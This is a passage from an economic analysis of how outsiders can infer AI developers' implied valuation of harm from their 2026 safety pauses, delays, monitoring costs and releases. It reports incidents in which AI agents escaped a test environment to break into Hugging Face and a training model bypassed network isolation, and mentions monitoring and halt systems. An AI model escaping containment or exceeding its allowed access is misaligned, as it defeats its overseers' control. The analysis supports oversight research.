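|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $150 million | $150 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $20 billion |

D matters as much as the cost, and outsiders know even less about it. An outsider who wants a safe minimum should use the lowest plausible cost and the highest plausible D, since errors in those directions can only make the minimum too low. A company that wants to look public-spirited has reason to use a high cost and a low D, which raise the minimum.

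Knowing how much a developer spent does not narrow R any further, because the minimum value of R depends only on the probability. A larger sum only implies that the harm must be larger too.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Step | When | What the company said about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | "Great cost", for its new security measures as a whole |
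| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Covered by the same statement |
| OpenAI extends its monitoring | From August | About 20% of the inference compute it monitors |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | No figure |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber features | From September | No figure |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September | "Real competitive cost" |
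| OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No figure |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to January 2027 | "Substantial" |

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published the post, and *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August.

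These steps didn't interrupt sales. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI's work on customer-facing products continued. A training pause costs money later, if it delays the next model. The illustration's figure of a tenth makes sense as the cost of such a delay. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, launching it two weeks late loses that extra revenue for two weeks.

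The true loss could be smaller, because OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations during the pause, which may have saved some of the time, and it could use idle chips for something else. The loss could also be much larger, because customers who leave for a rival's better model may not come back. If the delay cost OpenAI 1% of a year's revenue, the loss would be $400 million, and the minimum for V would rise from $15 billion to $40 billion.

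The only public dollar estimate is much lower. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have had to find out what its agents had done regardless of the value it put on future harm, so this spending is weak evidence about V.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported that on 20 September a model in training had exploited a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Under the same assumption of a tenth of revenue, the pause cost about $120 million.

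The inequality, though, depends on the cost OpenAI expected when it decided. If it thought the work would take four days, it initially accepted a loss of only about $44 million. Each further day was then a separate decision to give up another $11 million for whatever that day's work achieved.

The end of a pause can give a maximum for V in the same way. Suppose a third week of the August pause would have cost OpenAI another $77 million and lowered the probability of the harm by another 0.1 percentage points. By restarting, OpenAI would show that it valued the harm at no more than $77 billion. Combined with the earlier minimum, this would put V between $15 billion and $77 billion. Restarting would set no maximum if OpenAI had finished the security work, because a third week would then have achieved nothing.

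### Finished models held back

A company that withholds a finished model loses sales immediately, so the cost is easier to estimate than that of a training pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, cites an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the restriction cost $200 million a month for four months and lowered the chance of a serious cyberattack by two percentage points, the decision implies that Anthropic put the harm from such an attack at $40 billion or more.

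Payments from the partners who had access from April reduce the loss. A chip shortage would reduce it further, since Anthropic could not have made the lost sales anyway.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers could still buy the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue the newer model would have brought in. That loss may have been small, because many businesses wouldn't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so safety and product quality would both have been reasons to halt the rollout.

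The restrictions on Astra's cyber features sacrifice a narrower set of sales. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, so the company loses sales to security firms that it hasn't approved for fuller access. If those firms would have paid $100 million a year and the refusals lower the annual chance of a major attack by half a percentage point, V is at least $20 billion. An outsider would have to ask the firms what they would have paid.

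Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays".

### The running cost of monitoring

Monitoring costs money continuously, so the matching D is the reduction in the probability of harm over a year. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* correctly applies the figure only to the work that the system covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described it too broadly as "a fifth of the machine".

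Applying the monitoring overhead to a company's whole compute budget, instead of only the inference it monitors, inflates the inferred harm. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, including $1.5 billion on inference that it monitors. Monitoring costs 20% of that $1.5 billion, or $300 million a year. If it lowers the annual chance of a serious harm by one percentage point, V, the inferred cost of that harm, is at least $30 billion. An outsider who applied the 20% to the whole budget would put the monitoring cost at $2 billion and the minimum for V at $200 billion.

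OpenAI decides separately when to pause work after an alert, and pausing has its own cost. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they think the alert is probably false. The rule therefore implies a low probability cutoff for pausing. If pausing one run costs $100,000 and 2% of unresolved alerts are real, the rule is worthwhile when a violation would cause more than $5 million in harm and pausing would prevent all of it.

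Stopping research workloads has also become easier. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a control system that can halt a workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If this makes future pauses shorter or less disruptive, they will be weaker evidence of how much the company values avoiding the harm.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Earlier that month, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had said it didn't need to slow down. Both statements could be accurate if those environments were a small part of its training. In that case, the pause cost Anthropic little and gives a low minimum for V.

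The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was larger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment with human values. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

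Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up nearly half of that lead. Losing a tenth of revenue for six weeks would cost a developer about $115 million for every $10 billion of annual revenue.

Outsiders can't easily check the length of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that only Anthropic decides when the safety work is finished. If Anthropic's new computing clusters wouldn't have been ready until four weeks into the six-week delay, only the last two weeks cost it anything, and C is a third of what it would be for the full six weeks.

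There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened, however, because Anthropic disclosed it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches found the disclosure in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

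Anthropic also moved staff. Mathur reports that dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were joining them. If 150 people moved and each earns $1 million a year, their pay comes to $150 million a year. But Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so the cost of moving them is the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

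Some of their new work benefits the company directly. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its restricted clusters make it harder to steal its technology. A company that cared only about its trade secrets would pay for part of this. An outsider should therefore subtract the private benefit B from the cost before dividing:

V ≥ (C − B) / D.

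Here V is the harm excluding losses already counted in B. If the delay costs $500 million, better protection against theft is worth $350 million to Anthropic (B), and D is one percentage point, then V is at least $15 billion. Leaving out B would raise that minimum to $50 billion.

### Other reasons to accept a loss

Both OpenAI pauses followed incidents, so fear of further lawsuits, investigations or bad publicity could explain them. A pause that costs $150 million and lowers the chance of another break-in by ten percentage points pays for itself if a break-in would cost OpenAI at least $1.5 billion in damages and lost contracts. OpenAI could then choose to pause even if it gave no weight to harm to others.

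According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but OpenAI wrote in its own post that the incident was one of two developments that made the work more urgent. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. If OpenAI would have paused because of Astra alone, the pause is better evidence of its concern over future attacks. An outsider can't tell how much each development contributed.

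Anthropic said that no safety or security incident had prompted its November delay and that it had no credible concern that one had occurred. This makes the delay better evidence than a pause that follows a break-in, but Anthropic may still have gained in other ways. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because they admired a responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. Any such gains belong in B. For example, if a delay costs $150 million but helps win $100 million of business, the minimum for V in the original illustration falls from $15 billion to $5 billion.

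Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that several such choices were expensive, including the Mythos delay and very strict filters on biology requests. He also thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice, in ways that weren't obvious to the public. If a company had no practical way to avoid a choice, that choice doesn't set a minimum for V, however much it cost.

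The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the November delay announcement is very weak evidence that the delay cost the company little. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, which was worth close to $200 billion given the company value of around $1.3 trillion reported by Scripps News. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares by the end of the day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The prospectus had also disclosed most of the delay a month earlier, so the share price probably reflected it already.

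The companies may also have an incentive to stress how much they lost by acting alone, because both have called for rules that would bind their rivals. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI cited its losses from the September pause to argue for shared standards, so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei announced the training delay and proposed laws to slow the whole industry in the same essay. Neither company's statement gives enough detail to check the losses it describes.

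### Releases that went ahead

A developer's decision not to delay a release gives an upper bound on V. If waiting would have cost C and lowered the probability of harm by D, going ahead implies that V is at most C / D. Tech Trenches lists several such releases by Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. All three came after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace and before the company announced the training delay.

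Releases and delays together can bound V from both sides. Suppose that holding back either of two models would cost Anthropic $200 million. Anthropic expects that holding back the first would lower the probability of a serious harm by one percentage point, and that holding back the second, which has better filters, would lower it by 0.1 points. If it holds back the first and releases the second, it values the harm at between $20 billion and $200 billion. To make a real estimate, an outsider would need to know how much risk Anthropic thought each model added with its safeguards in place.

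OpenAI's earlier decision not to monitor all its research also implies a limit on V. Constantin reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If monitoring that work would have cost $1 million and OpenAI thought it would lower the chance of harm by 1 in 100,000, not monitoring implies a V of at most $100 billion. If OpenAI put the reduction at 1 in 1,000 after the incident, paying for monitoring would imply a V of at least $1 billion. Any V between $1 billion and $100 billion fits both decisions, so the change of policy doesn't show that OpenAI came to care more about the harm.

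When a government imposes a delay, the developer has not chosen to lose the sales. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that Amodei had told officials he saw no need to withdraw Fable. If an outsider counted the lost sales as money that Anthropic chose to give up, they would infer a minimum for V, but the company's preference for keeping Fable available implies a maximum.

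That maximum is probably very high. According to Mowshowitz, the software weaknesses Fable found in the demonstration that alarmed officials were ones that two other available models could also find easily, so Anthropic may have thought withdrawing Fable would prevent almost no harm. If a week's withdrawal would have cost $100 million and lowered the probability of a serious attack by 0.01 percentage points, refusing to withdraw it would show only that Anthropic put the harm from such an attack at $1 trillion or less.

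## Telling private cutoffs from social ones

A developer bears the losses from its own delays and restrictions, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model that it failed to designate. The best cutoff for the developer can therefore differ greatly from the best one for society.

### How the gap arises

Let a be the share of the social harm term that falls on the developer, and let b be the developer's own loss term divided by society's. The developer's cost ratio is then

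private R = (a × social harm term) / (b × social loss term) = (a / b) × social R.

If the social cutoff is 1%, the social R is 99. A developer that bears 1% of the harm and 25% of the loss has a private R of (0.01 / 0.25) × 99, or about 4, so its private cutoff is about 20%.

Suppose the social harm term is $9.9 billion and the social loss term is $100 million. At a probability of 10%, leaving the model undesignated costs society an expected $990 million, while designating it costs an expected $90 million. The developer bears $9.9 million of the first cost and $22.5 million of the second, so it saves $12.6 million by not designating the model, at a net cost to society of $900 million.

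The gap widens if rivals take the developer's customers. A customer who switches still gets a useful model, so society loses little even though the developer loses the sale. If a delay costs society $100 million and the developer $150 million, b is 150%. If a stays at 1%, the private cutoff rises to about 60%.

| Share of harm (a) | Share of loss (b) | Private R | Private cutoff | Compared with the social cutoff of 1% |
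|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 4.0 | 20% | Much too high |
| 1% | 150% | 0.66 | 60% | Much too high |
| 25% | 25% | 99 | 1% | The same |
| 50% | 10% | 495 | 0.2% | Too low |

When a equals b, a developer that cares only about its own costs still makes the best choice for society. When a is greater than b, the developer is too cautious. For example, students whose questions a filter blocks may lose a lot but keep paying their subscriptions, while a scandal could badly damage the company. Critics of drug regulators describe a similar incentive.

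The gap between the developer's cutoff and the social one is even larger when safeguards cost the same whether or not the model is dangerous. The developer then adopts them if p × a × e × H > b × S, so its cutoff is b/a times the social one. If the social cutoff is 1%, a is 1% and b is 25%, the developer's cutoff is 25%. If b is 150%, the cutoff rises to 150%, so the developer wouldn't adopt the safeguards even if it were certain the model was dangerous.

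### What determines the two shares

Anthropic's prospectus describes some of the costs that make up *a*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports its warning that people could sue the company over harm its models cause. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that failing to manage safety risks could hurt the company's brand and finances. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also thinks a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Some of the commercial damage from one company's mistake would therefore fall on its rivals.

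A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, so its owners could bear at most 13% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The share a is therefore likely to be smallest for the largest harms, which safety frameworks mainly cover.

Legal liability raises a. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei has argued that new regulation should not exempt AI companies from civil liability. If b is 25%, making a developer pay for a quarter of the harm would close the gap between the private and social cutoffs. If b is 150%, even full liability would leave a small gap, with a private cutoff of about 1.5%.

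The other share, b, depends on the restriction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over improving its own models. If Anthropic believes that, b is especially high for restrictions on automated research. Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers suggests a lower b. If such gains offset half of the developer's loss in the first example, b falls to 12.5% and the private cutoff to about 11%.

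A company may also care about costs that fall on others. Suppose it gives those costs 10% of the weight it gives its own. In the first example, it then counts 1% + 0.1 × 99%, or 10.9%, of the harm, and 25% + 0.1 × 75%, or 32.5%, of the loss. Its cutoff falls from 20% to about 3%. In the example where rivals take its customers, the same weight lowers the cutoff from 60% to about 12%. A modest concern for other people can close most of the gap between the private and social cutoffs, and a company's cutoff can lie anywhere between the two.

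An outsider can't tell from R alone where a developer falls on that scale. A developer with an R of 4 may be ignoring most of the harm in a case where the social R is 99, or it may have weighed everyone's costs fairly and concluded that the social R is 4. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider needs either an independent estimate of the social R or an event that changes the developer's own costs without changing society's.

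### Comparing the ratio with a public benchmark

The most direct test is to compare the developer's cutoff with one calculated from public estimates of harm and loss. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 can serve as an example, because their illustrative probabilities put Anthropic's cutoff between 2% and 10%. The example assumes that the safeguards would cost society $500 million and avert half of the harm from biological misuse.

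| Annual harm | Social cutoff | Anthropic's cutoff compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | Between a fifth as high and equal |
| $100 billion | 1% | 2 to 10 times as high |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 20 to 100 times as high |

The same two decisions make Anthropic look overcautious or reckless, depending on which outside estimate of the harm is right. Even a 25-fold gap between the private and social cutoffs, as when a is 1% and b is 25%, is smaller than the 100-fold uncertainty about the harm. The test could detect a gap that large only if better estimates narrowed the uncertainty.

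Legal definitions don't supply the missing benchmark. The California and New York laws that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* discusses define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions set a level of severity, but not how probable the harm must be or how much is worth giving up to avoid it. Under the Seoul commitments, frontier developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". If a company attached a probability to its threshold, outsiders could at least compare its decisions with its own promise.

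*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds, which would make companies easier to compare. But a company could meet these minimums and still use a cutoff well above society's. An outsider who treated the minimums as the social cutoff would miss that gap.

### Rival launches and fundraising

A rival's launch or a share sale can change how much a developer loses from a delay without changing the evidence about its own model. If the developer becomes less willing to designate models at such times, private costs may be influencing its decisions. Checking this requires dated records of test results, probabilities and decisions, which outsiders could compare with the dates of launches and share sales.

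The test also needs many decisions. Suppose a developer assesses 20 models and considers each 10% likely to have a capability. It designates eight of the ten it assesses in quiet months, but only four of the ten it assesses just after a rival's launch. If timing had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 8% of the time, so even an apparently strong commercial influence could be due to chance.

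No systematic study of this kind seems to exist for AI developers, but a few episodes are suggestive. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and announced its training delay eleven days after trading began. WPXI reports that the listing raised $81 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to have new products on sale then. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic released the products it needed that quarter on schedule and delayed only a training run.

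The dates are weak evidence on their own. If a company releases a major model every five weeks, more than a quarter of all dates will fall within ten days after a release. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus before the listing, so it made the decision before it had the investors' money.

An episode from the spring is somewhat more favourable to Anthropic. It kept Claude Mythos Preview restricted for weeks after OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release. If Anthropic had been responding mainly to lost sales, it would probably have widened access sooner. But it may have needed those weeks to build classifiers for a public version, and a release without them could have damaged its reputation.

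Fundraising can raise both a and b. A company about to sell shares wants revenue, but it also has more to lose from an incident that would frighten investors. If a and b both double, the cutoff doesn't change. A developer could then pass the test while ignoring nearly all the harm to other people.

A rival's new model may take the developer's customers and also give attackers another tool, so if the developer then changes its cutoff, the reason could be commercial or social.

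### Harms to the company and harms to others

Some failures mainly hurt the developer, such as the theft of its trade secrets, while others mainly hurt strangers. An outsider who knew what a company paid to prevent each kind could estimate the value of a directly.

Suppose a company pays $20 million to lower the probability of a theft by one percentage point, and the theft would cost it $2 billion. It then declines to pay $20 million for a filter that would lower the probability of an attack by one point, though the attack would do $10 billion of harm to other people. The company is acting as if the attack were no worse than a $2 billion loss of its own, so it is counting at most 20% of the harm. The two precautions cost the same and lower the probability by the same amount, so neither b nor a general reluctance to spend on small risks can explain the difference.

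The comparison requires dollar estimates of both harms, as well as records of the precautions the company rejected, which companies rarely publish. It also works only if the company trusts both estimates equally. A developer probably knows more about the value of its trade secrets than about the damage from an epidemic, so it may discount the estimate of the epidemic's damage, as the EPA may have done with its estimates of consumers' cancer risk.

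Many precautions, such as securing a model's weights, protect both the company and the public. Anthropic's record on the two kinds of harm doesn't follow a simple pattern of self-interest. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop, although a theft would hurt the company. The same month, it added filters against biological misuse, which would mostly hurt others. But it may have had other protection against insiders, or thought stopping them would be very expensive. Without the costs and probabilities, this contrast is only weak evidence about a.

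### Evaluators who saw the same evidence

If a developer and an outside evaluator examine the same test results and reach different verdicts, they must differ in their priors, in what they stand to lose from each kind of error, or in how they read the results. Asking the evaluator for a probability as well as a verdict helps narrow down which. Evaluators lose no sales when a developer delays a model, and a missed danger could ruin their reputation, so their verdicts may reflect a very low cutoff of their own.

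Comparing probabilities can also reveal a bias that would not show up in R. Suppose a developer's cutoff and the social cutoff are both 5%. Independent evaluators give the developer's model a 15% chance of having the capability, but the developer wants to release it and persuades itself that the chance is only 3%. It leaves the model undesignated, which is consistent with its cutoff. Private interest has biased the developer's probability estimate, even though its cost ratio is the one society would choose.

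The clearest case so far is METR's finding that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 might plausibly have crossed the automated-research threshold, whereas Anthropic's own Risk Report had put the acceleration just short of it. Self-interest would push a developer's estimate in that direction. But Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex gave less alarming results than OpenAI's, and OpenAI designated the model anyway. Because the two cases point in opposite directions, they don't establish a tendency.

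METR later studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. This estimate doesn't settle who was right about the July models, because the threshold doesn't use the previous year's rate as its baseline.

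Disagreements of this kind should become easier to find. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an external review when a Risk Report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to assess the risk. Reviewers see nearly everything Anthropic removed from it and must say publicly where they disagree and why. They can't have a financial interest in the company. The policy doesn't require them to give a probability, though, so outsiders may learn that a reviewer disagreed but not by how much.

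According to Amodei, Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They could record a probability before learning the company's, so that neither estimate would influence the other. An evaluator who depended on the company's goodwill for continued access might still hesitate to give an unwelcome number.

### Outcomes near the cutoff

An outsider could also wait to see whether the undesignated models turn out to have the capability. If 20% of the models that a developer left just below its cutoff later prove to have it, the cutoff must be about 20%. Economists call such comparisons outcome tests and use them to look for discrimination by lenders and police.

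An average over all the undesignated models gives very little information about those near the cutoff. Suppose three developers each leave ten models undesignated.

| Developer | Cutoff | Probabilities for the ten models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Nine at 0.1% and one at 4% | 0.5% |
| B | 5% | Ten at 4% | 4% |
| C | 20% | Nine at 0.1% and one at 15% | 1.6% |

A and B have the same cutoff, and C's is four times as high. The average makes B look the most careless only because B happened to build ten borderline models. It makes C look safer than B because C released nine trivial models that any developer would have left undesignated.

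Averages over designated models mislead in the same way. If most of the models a developer designates turn out to be harmless, the developer may be using a very low cutoff, or it may be using a moderate cutoff that several models only slightly exceeded. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models can't distinguish these explanations because it measured the average effect of having AI, not the effect of a model near anyone's cutoff.

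To isolate the marginal cases, an outsider needs the probability the developer recorded, before its decision, that each model had the capability. Without those records, the models that took longest to assess or that divided the company's staff would be a reasonable substitute. The outsider also has to find out later whether each model had the capability, without the near-random assignment of cases that helped the studies of radiologists and judges.

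The number of marginal models limits what the test can detect. Suppose an outsider finds 20 models just below various developers' cutoffs, and none turns out to have the capability. This would happen about 36% of the time if the true probability for such models is 5%, and about 82% of the time if it is 1%, so the result favours the lower figure only by a factor of 2.3. But if the true probability is 20%, as for the developer in the first example, the same result would occur only about 1% of the time. The test could therefore detect a very large gap with far fewer models than it would need to measure a small one. No one seems to have run it on AI models yet.

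### What developers write about their rivals

The three leading developers all connect their safety decisions to other companies' behaviour. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains that OpenAI's framework does so through marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models create. Google DeepMind's framework says its approach will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

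Neither idea depends on a company putting its own interests first. Google DeepMind's remark is about e, the share of the harm that safeguards avert. When attackers can switch to another model, e falls and the cutoff rises, whether the company counts its own costs or everyone's. OpenAI's concept concerns the harm rivals' models can do to the world, so it gives no reason to relax safeguards merely because a rival is selling more.

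A developer still has to estimate its own marginal risk, and its private interest can bias the estimate. Williams and Freund warn that a clause allowing a company to continue when its marginal risk is small gives the company an incentive to argue that the risk is small "even when it wasn't".

They also trace how Anthropic's version of this clause expanded. In the first policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with a lower level of protection for future models and promises more if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

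That is why the current policy has separate columns for Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | How it fits the two cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts | Fits both: a leader loses fewer customers by waiting, and waiting averts more harm |
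| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can | Fits a social cutoff better: Anthropic would wait while its rivals sold their models |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Fits both, since Anthropic limits what it will spend |

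The main weakness is the case between the first two rows, in which most rivals are careful and one is not. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor competitors who all meet the standard, so neither promise to delay applies. In June, Tech Trenches wrote that an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse to slow down. From society's point of view, the right response would depend on how much damage the careless rival could do. If that rival had few users and a much weaker model, Anthropic's delay might still prevent most of the harm.

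These conditions are minimums, however. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and Anthropic did not wait for rivals before its November training delay. The delay went further than Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus suggested. The review concluded that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

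### Whose benefits count

Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about whose costs count. In it, Anthropic says it aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", and it must make this comparison in its Risk Reports. If Anthropic follows this policy, it uses a social cutoff.

But a company that believes its own success is good for the world can count its private losses as social ones. In the earlier dollar example, the social harm term was $9.9 billion and the social loss term was $100 million. Suppose the company adds $500 million to the loss because it thinks the world benefits from having a careful developer at the frontier. Its R falls from 99 to 16.5, and its cutoff rises from 1% to about 5.7%. The higher cutoff would be right if the $500 million estimate were accurate. An outsider would find it very hard to tell this company from one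 that was only protecting its market share.

Anthropic's policy allows arguments of this kind. When the company justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, its benefit analysis can include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to move other developers towards safer practices when it leads. He also acknowledges that its lead speeds up the whole field, and that its example still has some effect when it is behind. Mowshowitz uses the last point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to question whether the company needs to race at all. The social value of Anthropic's lead is the extra influence minus the extra acceleration, which could be negative.

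The policy does add some checks. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If it relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so requiring the trust's approval may be a weaker check than it looks.

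Company leaders have also said that commercial pressure shouldn't decide these questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Such statements can't establish what cutoff a company uses. If they are accurate, though, we would expect that losing customers to an equally safe rival wouldn't make a developer less willing to designate a model.

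### The case for relaxing when rivals don't

The main objection to this approach is that a developer that cares only about society would often behave like a selfish one. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, restricting one's own prevents little harm and still deprives legitimate users. If a share m of the harm would occur anyway through rivals' models, the harm term in the developer's decision shrinks to (1 − m) times its original value.

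With a social R of 99 and m at 96%, R falls to about 4 and the cutoff rises to about 20%, exactly the same as for the developer that bears 1% of the harm and 25% of the loss. The first company is entirely public-spirited and the second cares only about its own costs, but an observer couldn't tell them apart by their decisions while those numbers stay the same.

A delay may increase the harm if it sends customers to a company with worse safeguards, or if it leaves defenders without a model as good as the attackers'. A careful developer that falls far behind may also lose the ability to do useful safety research on the most capable models. In any of these cases, a public-spirited developer should care about its sales, because its losses are partly society's. An outsider who concludes that it is selfish because it responds to a rival's commercial success could be seriously mistaken.

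This argument is sound for a single developer that can't influence the others, but it is less convincing as a justification for a whole industry. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models that could together cause $10 billion of harm, and restricting each model would cost $200 million. If only one company acts, attackers switch to another model and the company averts just $100 million of harm, so acting isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. If all five act, they avert $8 billion of harm for $1 billion, which is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 12.5%. All five companies can therefore be right that acting alone would achieve little and still cause a disaster that they would all have paid to avoid.

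There are therefore two social cutoffs, one for a company acting alone and a lower one for companies acting together. Anthropic's two columns roughly correspond to them. Its policy also requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is small. This would help outsiders see when a decision depends on marginal risk, but they could check the calculation only if the company stated its estimate of m.

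The same reasoning explains why developers call for common rules. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Common rules would lower m, because rivals would cause less of the harm anyway, and would lower b, because customers couldn't switch to a less restrictive developer. They would not change a. In the earlier example, reducing b from 150% to 25% lowers the private cutoff from 60% to 20%, still far above the social cutoff of 1%.

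### Safeguards or sales

A rival's safeguards and sales can change separately, which offers a way to tell commercial developers from public-spirited ones. The table compares a commercial developer that bears 1% of the harm and 25% of the loss with a public-spirited one that counts harms and losses equally no matter who bears them. Losing customers raises the commercial developer's b to 150%. An unprotected rival model would cause 90% of the harm anyway.

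| What a rival does | Commercial developer's cutoff | Public-spirited developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 1% |
| Launches a well-protected model that takes customers | 60% | 1% |
| Gives away an unprotected model that few customers want | 20% | 9% |
| Launches an unprotected model that takes customers | 60% | 9% |

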